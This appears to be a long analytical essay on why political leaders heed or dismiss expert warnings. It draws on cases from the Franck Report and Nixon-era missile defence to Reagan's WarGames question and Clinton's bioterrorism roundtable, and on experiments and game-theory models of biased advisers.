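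Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Compton had attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save, and added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

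The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up in May with Truman's approval, was the official body that mattered (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Interim Committee*, 2014). On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished, it concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its scientific panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel told the government on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

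The panel mentioned that some scientists wanted a demonstration, and gave their reason in a sentence. But it judged the idea mainly by whether it would make Japan surrender, while Franck's group had been most concerned about what would happen afterwards. Compton had appointed Franck's group, belonged to the panel and written the covering note, so he had unusual control over how the Chicago scientists' case reached Washington.

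The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. The Interim Committee accepted the military advice on 21 June but reduced the diplomatic advice to a remark for Truman to make at the Potsdam conference, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and left his interpreter behind to keep the conversation casual. Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's advice, thought this was too casual.

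### What Truman saw

In July Szilard organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them (*Petition from Leo Szilard and Other Scientists to President Harry S Truman*). Sixty-nine people signed it in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium. According to WGBH, Groves had the petition classified and made sure Truman did not see it.

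Truman may have known much less about the plan for the atomic bombings than people usually assume. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics (Thomas, 2026, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*), Wellerstein argues that Truman realised Hiroshima was a city rather than a military base only after the bombing, and that he had no warning of the second bomb. Part of the evidence is Truman's Potsdam journal, where he wrote that he and Stimson had agreed on a "purely military" target. Wellerstein has also found no document from the time showing that Truman saw the order to drop the bombs. According to an excerpt linked from Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), nobody ever asked Truman to decide whether to hold a demonstration of the bomb.

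Most historians have assumed that Truman saw the order, and Wellerstein presents his own view as an interpretation. The missing documents do not prove that nobody told Truman in conversation. But if Wellerstein is right, historians should not count the Franck Report as advice that Truman considered and rejected, because it probably never got past Stimson's staff and the Interim Committee. Szilard's memorandum came closer to reaching him. Truman knew roughly what it was about, since he had told Connelly where to send Szilard, but nothing in Szilard's account shows that Truman read it.

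The project's officials still controlled the Franck Report after the war, and they removed several sentences about politics as well as technical details before allowing Rabinowitch to publish it in 1946. Wellerstein later deciphered a line that a censor had blacked out and typed over. It expressed the fear that using the bomb without notice might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

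Truman heard official advice against the hydrogen bomb before he decided to go ahead with it in January 1950. The General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the government's most influential group of scientific advisers, had unanimously opposed a crash programme in October 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, campaigned for the bomb along with Lawrence, Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon. Strauss was well connected in the administration. He told an interviewer for the Truman Library that he visited Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, at Johnson's request in January 1950 and learned that Johnson had recommended him as the commission's next chairman. His connections do not establish what persuaded Truman.

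### Missile defence from Eisenhower to Nixon

Four presidents in a row heard scientists advise against building a defence against nuclear missiles. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe this in *Advising or Legitimizing*, part of a 1974 book on government science advice. Eisenhower consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee after Sputnik and decided that the technology was inadequate. John F. Kennedy attacked him for this during the 1960 campaign, but Kennedy's own science advisers changed his mind soon after the election. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson also refused to build a system, partly because it would have cost about $20 billion on top of spending on the Vietnam War.

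Two years later Johnson gave way on missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were campaigning openly for it, with support from powerful committees in Congress. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, opposed it and brought Johnson together with every former presidential science adviser and every past and current director of Pentagon research. All of them argued against it except John Foster, the current director, but Johnson was not impressed. On 14 September 1967 Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence a campaign issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system, supposedly to protect the country from China.

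In the same speech, McNamara named seven of these scientists as opponents of a larger system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that six of them also opposed the light system. Primack and von Hippel concluded that the light system's real purpose was to protect Johnson from the Republicans.

Some of the scientists, including Hans Bethe and Herbert York, then took their case to Congress and the public. Nixon announced a revised version of the system, called Safeguard, on 14 March 1969. The Pentagon later listed PSAC among the bodies it had consulted, but admitted under questioning from Senator William Fulbright that it had consulted PSAC three days after the announcement. The administration let one PSAC member, Gordon MacDonald, testify, while the others kept their objections confidential. Even MacDonald supported only a very limited system, and a senator remarked on how similar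 his conclusion was to that of an opposing witness.

David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that he had discussed the review with Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist with no connection to the Pentagon. Two days later, Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision to build Safeguard was unwise.

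The misrepresentation went further in 1970. Foster told senators that he had asked a panel of scientists to put politics aside and say whether Safeguard's equipment would do the job, and that the panel had reported that it would. The panel's chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, ran an institute that worked on missile defence for the government. Panel members Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger wrote to the Senate committee's chairman to deny that the panel had found this, and Goldberger told the senators that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle. The Pentagon released the confidential report a month later. The panel had concluded that a more cost-effective system could protect American missile bases. Its members had not agreed on whether Safeguard could protect the population from a Chinese attack.

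Much the same happened with the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying to develop. Richard Garwin of PSAC led a review that Nixon had requested. In April 1970 Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, wrote to Congressman Henry Reuss that the administration would not release Garwin's report, and that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel believe that DuBridge meant to mislead Reuss about its conclusions. Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress, and environmentalists sued to obtain the report.

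### The end of PSAC

The White House came to see the scientists' testimony as disloyalty. *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002) describes the result. PSAC members went to their last meeting, in the autumn of 1972, expecting to discuss how to improve their relations with the president. Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late, and the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was coming out, told him, "We've been fired."

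In January 1973 Nixon's aides told Guyford Stever, director of the National Science Foundation, that the foundation would take over much of the work of the White House science office. Stever said they still needed something like the President's Science Advisory Committee, and they replied that this would not happen. Congress had 60 days to respond to the reorganisation but did nothing, and most of the foundation's board welcomed the change.

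Stever considers it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council got a much larger staff and took over many of the military questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. On PSAC's newer subjects, such as food and the environment, the answers were less clear and new White House offices competed with the scientists. Johnson also lost confidence in the scientists as the Vietnam War went on. These changes left PSAC with few defenders, but the public dissent is probably why even its name was, as Stever puts it, "anathema" to Nixon's staff.

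The administration retreated a little in July 1973, when it named Stever science adviser and promised him direct access to the president and a role in national security. But in August 1974 James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, told a House committee that the adviser reported to the Secretary of the Treasury and did not deal with defence at all. That month, in *Memorandum for Bill Baroody*, Whitehead (1974) warned a colleague on Gerald Ford's staff that relations with scientists had become "a bit strained" and advised inviting people from outside the usual circle of academic physicists to meet the president. The 1976 law restored the White House office and the adviser, but not PSAC.

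The European Commission also abolished the post of single adviser to its president in 2014, and now relies on a group of advisers. A group may be harder to blame for unwelcome advice than one named person, though the Commission could dissolve it just as easily.

### Speaking out or keeping quiet

Presidents have good reasons to want confidential advice. An adviser who may soon testify against a policy is risky to consult while the policy is still uncertain, and a president who expects such testimony will consult someone else. Killian, who had publicly opposed the missile defence, told the House committee that a president should be sure of an adviser's "undivided support and loyalty". He also wanted the adviser to judge weapons independently of the armed services.

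But confidentiality protects advisers only if officials describe their advice honestly. PSAC's members kept quiet in 1969, and the Pentagon used the committee's name to suggest support it had not given. Drell and Goldberger had also served on a confidential panel, and the public learned its conclusions only because the two men objected. Their letters corrected a false statement about their own work, which made them much easier to defend than an open campaign against the president's policy would have been.

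Primack and von Hippel wanted the government to routinely publish the technical basis for such decisions. They pointed out that Congress had debated Safeguard's general capabilities without revealing classified details. Publication would remove most opportunities for misrepresentation, and advisers could still keep their political recommendations private. But it would not have saved PSAC's relationship with Nixon, because an honest technical report on Safeguard was itself embarrassing.

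### Which explanation fits?

The simplest explanation is that these warnings conflicted with existing plans, but this is incomplete, because warnings almost always conflict with somebody's plan and leaders still heed some of them. Roosevelt and Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly, Byrnes wanted to impress Russia, and the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation. Kennedy, however, had publicly committed himself to missile defence and still dropped it when his advisers objected.

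Missile defence is a fairly good test because scientists gave all four presidents the same main objection, that an attacker could get through the defence. The technology changed over the decade, and China tested its first nuclear device in 1964, but the political risk of refusing to deploy a system changed more. In 1957 the Army and the Air Force were promoting rival systems, and the Air Force cast doubt on the Army's. By 1967 the Joint Chiefs were united, Congress was pressing Johnson to act, and Nixon had found a way to use a refusal against him. Johnson set the objection aside even though the scientists had met with him and almost all agreed with one another.

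Rivals with better access did matter in other cases. Cherwell could talk to Churchill whenever he liked, and Byrnes relied on Groves for his facts about uranium. The lack of a proposal for action is a weaker explanation. Bohr's plan was vague about what Roosevelt should say to Stalin, but Franck's group described a demonstration in some detail, and the opponents of Safeguard only wanted the president not to build it.

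Fear of leaks mainly shut out advisers whose arguments leaders had already rejected. Churchill dismissed Bohr's arguments in May 1944, four months before anyone ordered enquiries into him. The scientists who opposed missile defence went to Congress after Johnson had rejected their advice in private. In both cases the suspicion that followed made it harder for the same people to be heard again.

Timing also counted against several of these warnings. Franck's group and PSAC both reported after the decisive recommendation or announcement, when officials would have had to reverse themselves to agree. An earlier opportunity to consider how to use the bomb came on 22 September 1944, when Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use it on Japan or test it at home and use it only as a threat. Bush replied that the question needed careful discussion but could wait "for quite a time",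 and Roosevelt agreed.

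## What makes a leader pay attention to a warning?

Two American presidents took up a technical danger after coming across it in fiction. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked whether that could really happen. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a genetically engineered virus, and in April 1998 he met a group of experts on biological weapons. Aides later said a *Mission: Impossible* film had a similar effect on Joe Biden.

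Specialists had already described both dangers, but the records of the two cases do not fully show that leaders respond to stories and ignore evidence. A study of Brazilian mayors suggests that politicians will also act on plain research findings.

### "WarGames" and the computer directive

*Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) described most of the problem sixteen years before the film. Willis Ware, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, wrote the paper for a computing conference. He listed weaknesses in a computer system's staff, hardware, software and communications, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might have reason to target a computer network.

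The popular account of Reagan's part comes from *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* repeats its main scene. On 8 June 1983, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length. In Kaplan's telling, he then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

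The documents confirm what the government did but don't show why. Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* on 17 September 1984. It begins by describing how the rapid growth of computing and telecommunications had created "significant security challenges". The CIA's undated draft of the same title refers to a "hostile intelligence threat", which is closer to Ware's concern about foreign spies than to a teenager with a modem.

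Official bodies were also working on computer security. In October 1983 the General Accounting Office told Congress that federal agencies' computers were vulnerable and that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to a summary of its *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). A House subcommittee published its own report in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive.

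The CIA's archive dates another draft, the agency's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), to 1 September 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question. If the date is right, officials had a twelve-page text ready quickly. The president's interest may have hurried them, or they may have started before he saw the film. Kaplan's story is plausible, and a question from the president would have given the work a priority that a conference paper could not. But the story rests on people's memories, and even if it is accurate, it does not show that there would have been no directive without *WarGames*.

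### "The Cobra Event" and the 1998 roundtable

Clinton's case is better documented because he talked about it while he was still president. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said *The Cobra Event* had interested him, especially because its author, Richard Preston, listed sources that seemed "fairly credible". He had also read a novel about terrorists who shut down telephone networks, but could not remember its title.

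In the same interview, Clinton gave other reasons for his concern, including the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the size of the former Soviet biological weapons programme. He said he had been asking his staff to think about the subject for "a long, long time". He had an obvious motive to present himself as far-sighted, but the attacks all came before the novel.

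*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a critical history based on documents and nine interviews, draws on Clinton's autobiography to explain how he found the novel. At a private gathering in late December 1997, Clinton asked Craig Venter, who ran a genetics institute, whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said it was possible and recommended the novel. Clinton had therefore asked about the threat before he read the novel. He then asked officials and members of Congress to read it too, and John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, told him the plot was "theoretically plausible".

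Some details are less certain. Crowley writes in *Germs*, a review of a book by three New York Times reporters, that Clinton pressed the novel on Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. The review also quotes an unnamed national security official as saying that Clinton became "obsessed" with biological weapons.

The roundtable took place on 10 April 1998. The White House announcement, *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998), lists seven outside experts, including Venter and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. It mentions the president's "longstanding interest" but not the novel. Nine months later, in *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) joked that he had been relieved to have experts to cite, so that nobody thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night". Steven Simon, who worked on counterterrorism at the White House, believed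 that Clinton had made up his mind before the meeting.

If Simon was right, the experts influenced the size of the programme more than they influenced Clinton's belief in the threat. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, first suggested spending about $100 million a year on civilian defences. Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much, and the group asked for almost $2 billion over five years. In June 1998 Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million in extra funds, and in January 1999 he proposed nearly $1.4 billion for protection against chemical and biological terrorism.

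### Who put the danger into the story?

Preston had help from people inside the government. According to Wright, Richard Danzig, a defence official who was worried about biological attacks, helped him gain access and offered literary suggestions. Young advised him, as did Bill Patrick, who had worked on the old American biological weapons programme. Young, Lederberg and Venter later helped the White House choose the experts for the roundtable, and all three took part. Some of the participants had commercial interests in the field.

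Clinton therefore had less independent confirmation than he may have thought. A scientist recommended a novel that specialists had helped shape, and a panel that included the scientist and one of those specialists then told him the danger was real. Each step must have made the next more convincing, though the same few people were involved throughout.

White House staff also used fiction deliberately. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism policy, thought most departments were not taking biological attacks seriously. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told him to frighten the Cabinet members as he had frightened Berger. In March 1998 Clarke gathered about forty senior officials for a secret exercise. William Haseltine, the head of a genetics company, supplied an imaginary virus that looked like smallpox but killed its victims with an incurable fever. The officials soon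 discovered they did not know who would identify the disease or impose a quarantine. Nobody at the exercise discussed whether terrorists could make such a virus.

The sceptics' evidence was less dramatic. Wright cites a study of 269 claims about the use of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only 27 substantiated cases involving terrorist groups. Most of these went no further than interest, threats or attempts to obtain an agent. In five of the cases, terrorists used or tried to use an agent, and only one attack was known to have hurt people. In September 1997 the General Accounting Office reported that American intelligence agencies thought terrorists were more likely to use bombs than chemical or biological weapons, which were harder to make effective and had unpredictable results. Paul Pillar, the deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, accepted that a biological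 attack was possible but thought the attention to it was drawing money away from work against more likely kinds of terrorism.

According to Wright, Clinton and his senior advisers were apparently unaware of the scepticism elsewhere in Washington. Her evidence shows that some of his staff had heard it, because Pillar attended meetings of Clarke's counterterrorism group fairly regularly. But the seven experts at the roundtable almost completely agreed about the size of the threat, so a president who relied on that meeting would not have known about the dispute.

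The sceptics' method also had a weakness, because past attacks are limited evidence about a technology that is making new kinds of attack possible. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by posting letters containing anthrax, which was serious but far smaller than the epidemic in the novel. Clinton's own forecast in January 1999 was fairly careful. He said that people should not worry much about an attack in the very near term, but that some group would very probably use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within the next few years.

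### Selective attention

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo offers an explanation of why leaders and official bodies can notice different things about the same danger. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she studied how governments judge whether a rival country is hostile. She argues in her "selective attention thesis" that leaders pay most attention to information that fits their expectations and theories, or that is vivid, meaning concrete, emotionally engaging and close to their own experience. Intelligence organisations, she argues, rely on the indicators they have the most expertise in collecting, usually counts of weapons and troops.

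She tested this against two simpler theories. In the first, observers judge a rival by its military strength. In the second, they look for actions that a state only pretending to be peaceful would be less likely to take, such as withdrawing an army from a foreign country. Promises should count for little under either theory, since anyone can make them.

Yarhi-Milo examined British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter presidency and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case, she checked whether opinions changed when the theories predicted they would. She also looked at the reasons people gave at the time, to avoid mistaking a coincidence for a cause.

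Neville Chamberlain trusted his personal impression of Hitler. After they met in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some members of the Cabinet thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. When intelligence reports that winter suggested that Hitler might attack the West, Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of his ambassador in Berlin. He changed his mind in March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands, breaking the assurances Hitler had given him in person.

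The British military chiefs relied mostly on counts of German forces, which worked little better. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

Carter's view of the Soviet Union changed sharply after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Yarhi-Milo thinks the invasion's emotional effect on Carter mattered, as well as its being a costly action. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, continued to believe that Soviet aims were merely opportunistic. American intelligence estimates in those years hardly mentioned costly actions and were based on the growth of Soviet forces.

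Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summit meetings. By mid-1988 he and George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had decided that Soviet aims had changed. They pointed to the withdrawal from Afghanistan and to Soviet political reforms, but Reagan also repeatedly cited his personal impressions of Gorbachev. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who had met the Soviet leaders less often, never changed his mind.

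Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under Carter, had never met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but Carter had. Turner said that when they disagreed in briefings about what Brezhnev would do next, he felt he had to allow that the president might understand the man better.

Yarhi-Milo does not try to say which judgments were correct, but her cases suggest that vividness is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. Vivid impressions misled Chamberlain badly, while Reagan's impression of Gorbachev proved much more accurate than the intelligence estimates. She acknowledges that the British case is weaker evidence about official bodies than the American ones, because the Foreign Office, not the military chiefs, was responsible for reporting on German politics.

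Her theory concerns foreign governments, so applying it to warnings about technology is an extrapolation. It fits Clinton fairly well. He already expected terrorists to look for new weapons, and the novel gave him a concrete picture of what one might do. In the 1999 interview he described a crop duster spraying a crowd of 10,000 people on the Mall in Washington. His critics at the General Accounting Office and the CIA relied on the evidence they had, the record of past attacks. But the theory can just as easily explain why a warning fails. Churchill's meeting with Niels Bohr in 1944 was personal and memorable, and it left Churchill more suspicious of Bohr.

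### Power and advice in the laboratory

Historical cases cannot separate the effect of power from everything else about a president. Psychologists have tried to do so with a simple task. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The researchers measure how far the participant moved towards the advice:

weight given to advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

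Someone who first estimates 100, hears an adviser say 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Averaging the two estimates would give it a weight of 0.5.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power consistently used advice less, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. The second used an advice task and asked participants how powerful they felt. In the last two, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others. In the fourth, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

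*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012), by Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, reports four experiments on how feeling powerful affects people's use of advice from experts and novices. Participants who felt little or moderate power gave experts more weight than novices, while those who felt very powerful discounted both. The researchers attributed this discounting to confidence and a feeling of competing with the adviser. Powerful participants listened more to experts than to novices when the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative.

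The second paper needs some caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. This paper was not among the four at the centre of that case. See's group had reached the same basic result separately, but the finding about experts and novices depends more on the paper Gino co-wrote.

### Mayors who wanted evidence

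For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they offered to sell mayors and other officials the results of policy evaluations. The officials were willing to pay, and they changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, which suggests that they were judging the quality of the evidence and not just being polite. On average, they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

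In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work. The letters were also simple to send. Telling a mayor about this research made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt them. The information did not change most mayors' decisions, but the effect is large for a short presentation with no film, novel or frightening exercise.

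These results conflict with the laboratory studies less than they seem to, because the laboratory task measures whether people will revise an answer they have just given, and a mayor who had never thought about reminder letters had no answer to defend. The letters were also cheap, were expected to raise revenue, and did not require the mayor to give up an existing plan. A president whose scientists advise him to drop a missile defence system is more like the laboratory participants, because he has already taken a position and can follow the advice only by admitting that someone else's judgment is better.

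Reagan and Clinton were in some ways more like the mayors. Both received answers to questions they had asked, and neither seems to have had a firm view of the technical details. Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences that he had not been very good at chemistry and biology. The actions that followed were also fairly easy for a president to accept. A computer security directive and a stockpile of vaccines cost money and may have annoyed some departments, but they didn't require either man to abandon a weapon or reverse a promise.

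### Students, mayors and presidents

The effect of power on advice could be stronger in a head of government than in a laboratory participant. A participant may feel powerful for half an hour, while a president holds power for years and has usually reached office by trusting his own judgment when other people doubted it. The effect could also be weaker, because a president has staff whose job is to point out mistakes, and has much more to lose by ignoring them than a participant has from a bad estimate. See's survey of professionals suggests that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, but it cannot show that power caused it.

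The mayors are a better comparison, since they are elected, run governments and have to live with the results. But many Brazilian municipalities are small, and their mayors may have few other sources of research. A president receives far more advice than anyone could read, so the main difficulty is getting a warning noticed. The evidence also differed, because researchers could tell the mayors what had happened when other governments sent reminder letters. Nobody could have shown Roosevelt the results of an earlier nuclear arms race, or told Clinton how often a new kind of engineered virus had caused an epidemic.

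## When should a leader believe an adviser with an interest in the answer?

People who understand a new technology often make it, sell it or depend on it for funding. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much a leader can still learn from them. Advice from a biased adviser is most credible when it goes against the bias, but the leader has to know what the bias is to recognize this. A second adviser helps most when the two have opposite biases.

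### A warning from an optimist

Randall Calvert argued in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985 that a rational leader may do well to choose a biased adviser, even when biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind.

For example, suppose 200 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so the leader starts with a 20% chance of danger. An optimist, who dislikes raising alarms, warns about half of the dangerous technologies and 2% of the safe ones. That makes 100 correct warnings and 16 false ones, so a warning from the optimist raises the chance of danger to 86%. An alarmist warns about 98% of the dangerous technologies and half of the safe ones. That makes 196 correct warnings and 400 false ones, so a warning from the alarmist raises the chance only to 33%.

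| Adviser | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 86% | 11% |
| Alarmist | 33% | 1% |

The alarmist is more useful for reassurance, since only four of the 404 technologies that the alarmist lets pass are dangerous.

Which adviser a leader needs depends on what the leader would do without advice. A leader who restricts a technology only when danger is more likely than not would leave this one alone at 20%. The alarmist can't change that decision, because even a warning raises the chance only to 33%, but a warning from the optimist can. A leader who restricts anything with more than a 10% chance of danger would restrict this technology without advice. The optimist can't change that decision, because the optimist's silence lowers the chance only to 11%, but the alarmist's silence would. Each leader therefore learns more from the adviser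 who shares the leader's own inclination. Calvert concluded that "selective exposure", which can look like closed-mindedness, is sometimes sensible.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy and claimed that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader information that a neutral adviser cannot. This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a neutral adviser warns about 80% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones. The chance of danger after a warning from the neutral adviser is then 67%, compared with 86% after one from the optimist, but the neutral adviser catches 160 of the 200 dangerous technologies and the optimist only 100. A leader who acts when the chance of danger is above 50% would make 120 mistakes per 1,000 technologies with the neutral adviser and 116 with the optimist, so the bias makes little difference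 to this leader.

An honest adviser's opinion can still be weak evidence. Edward Teller probably believed what he said about missile defence, but he was so optimistic about it that his "Unquestionably" to Admiral Watkins in 1983 told Watkins little. Ernest Lawrence had argued for more nuclear tests in 1957, so his willingness to accept a test ban the next year was better evidence for a ban than support from I. I. Rabi, who had favoured one for some time.

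The advice to choose a like-minded source also depends on how the source is biased. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, in which a source distorts its reports, from bias by omission, in which it leaves things out. They show that the best choice reverses with bias by omission. Suppose two sources never say anything false but often say nothing. One proves danger in 30% of dangerous cases, and the other in 70%. A leader who expects the technology to be safe needs the source that proves danger more often, because only proof of danger would change the decision.

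### How much can a biased adviser convey?

Calvert's adviser has fixed habits, but a shrewder one would choose each statement for its effect on the leader. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. In the simplest version, the severity of a danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The leader wants a response that matches the severity, while the adviser wants one that is lower by a fixed amount, b. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted. The adviser faces no direct penalty for any statement, and the leader cannot check what the adviser says.

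Exact figures cannot work when the adviser has such an interest. If b is 0.05 and the leader believes every number, an adviser who sees a severity of 0.70 will report 0.65. A leader who realises this will add 0.05, the adviser will then subtract more, and the leader will learn nothing from the numbers. Vague statements can work because they make small distortions impossible. An adviser who can only choose between "serious" and "mild" may prefer to say "serious" when that is true, because "mild" would produce a much weaker response than even the adviser wants.

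The number of usable statements follows from the cases on the border between two of them, where the adviser must like both responses equally. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, shows that this makes each range of severities 4b longer than its neighbour. If there are N ranges and they add up to 1, the shortest has length

(1 − 2N(N−1)b) ÷ N

This must be more than zero, so the adviser can use N ranges only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. At b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three.

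At b = 0.05, an adviser who wants less action can say "mild" for any severity below 0.533, "serious" from there up to 0.867 and "extreme" above that. The leader responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.267, 0.700 or 0.933 respectively. At the first cut-point, 0.533, the adviser wants a response of 0.483, which is equally far from 0.267 and 0.700, and so is indifferent between saying "mild" and "serious". "Mild" covers more than half of all cases and "extreme" only the top 13%, so a reluctant adviser's reassurance is vague and the strongest warning is precise. This is close to Calvert's conclusion, even though this adviser chooses words strategically.

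*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula for the value of such advice. The last column of this table uses that formula.

| Gap between leader and adviser (b) | Most statements the adviser can use | Reduction in the leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

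If an adviser would say the same thing whatever the facts, the leader learns nothing from the advice. In this model, the leader and the adviser lose equally when the leader's estimate gets worse, so even a biased adviser would benefit from some way to prove that a report was true.

These figures are the best case the theory allows. A leader can always ignore an adviser, who then has no reason to say anything useful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces the original proof, which contained errors, but the theorem still holds.

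Real advisers may be more honest than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than they would if they only wanted to get their way. The researchers tested eight AI models as advisers in the same game and found a much larger effect. The models mostly stated the true value plus their own bias, so a leader who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some could state the theory's ranges correctly when told how many there should be, so inability to play strategically doesn't fully explain the result. But the models had nothing real to gain, unlike a company whose sales depend on a president's decision.

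The gap between what an adviser wants and what the leader wants can also change with events. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, and this difference grows when demand is strong. Good news about the market therefore makes the manager less believable about local problems, even though the two are unrelated. If this carries over to technology, a leader should be more careful about a seller's safety assurances during a boom than during a slump.

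Some advisers, such as a company that opposes every restriction, want the same decision whatever the facts. A leader can learn nothing from such a company's general statements about safety, but its comparisons may still be useful. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy one at most. The seller can't credibly say that both are good, but has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the customer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A company that opposes all regulation could similarly be believable about which of two risks is worse, if it expected the same amount of regulation either way. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is. The seller is only indifferent between the two statements, so a slightly higher profit on one product could give it a reason to lie.

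### Adding another adviser

The problem is much easier when the leader can check the adviser's facts. Suppose a company has a safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and can hide the grade but not forge it. If the leader treats a hidden grade as a 3, the average, companies with a 4 or a 5 will reveal theirs. The average hidden grade then falls to 2, so companies with a 3 will reveal theirs, and soon only those with a 1 have any reason to hide it. A leader who assumes the worst about anything a company withholds can therefore learn all the checkable facts from the company alone.

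Milgrom and Roberts argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a leader may not need competition between interested parties if the leader is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. But a leader who does not know that a safety test exists cannot be suspicious when nobody mentions it. For less informed leaders, competition alone is not generally enough, though it works better when the parties have strongly opposed interests, because each side then has a reason to disclose what the other leaves out.

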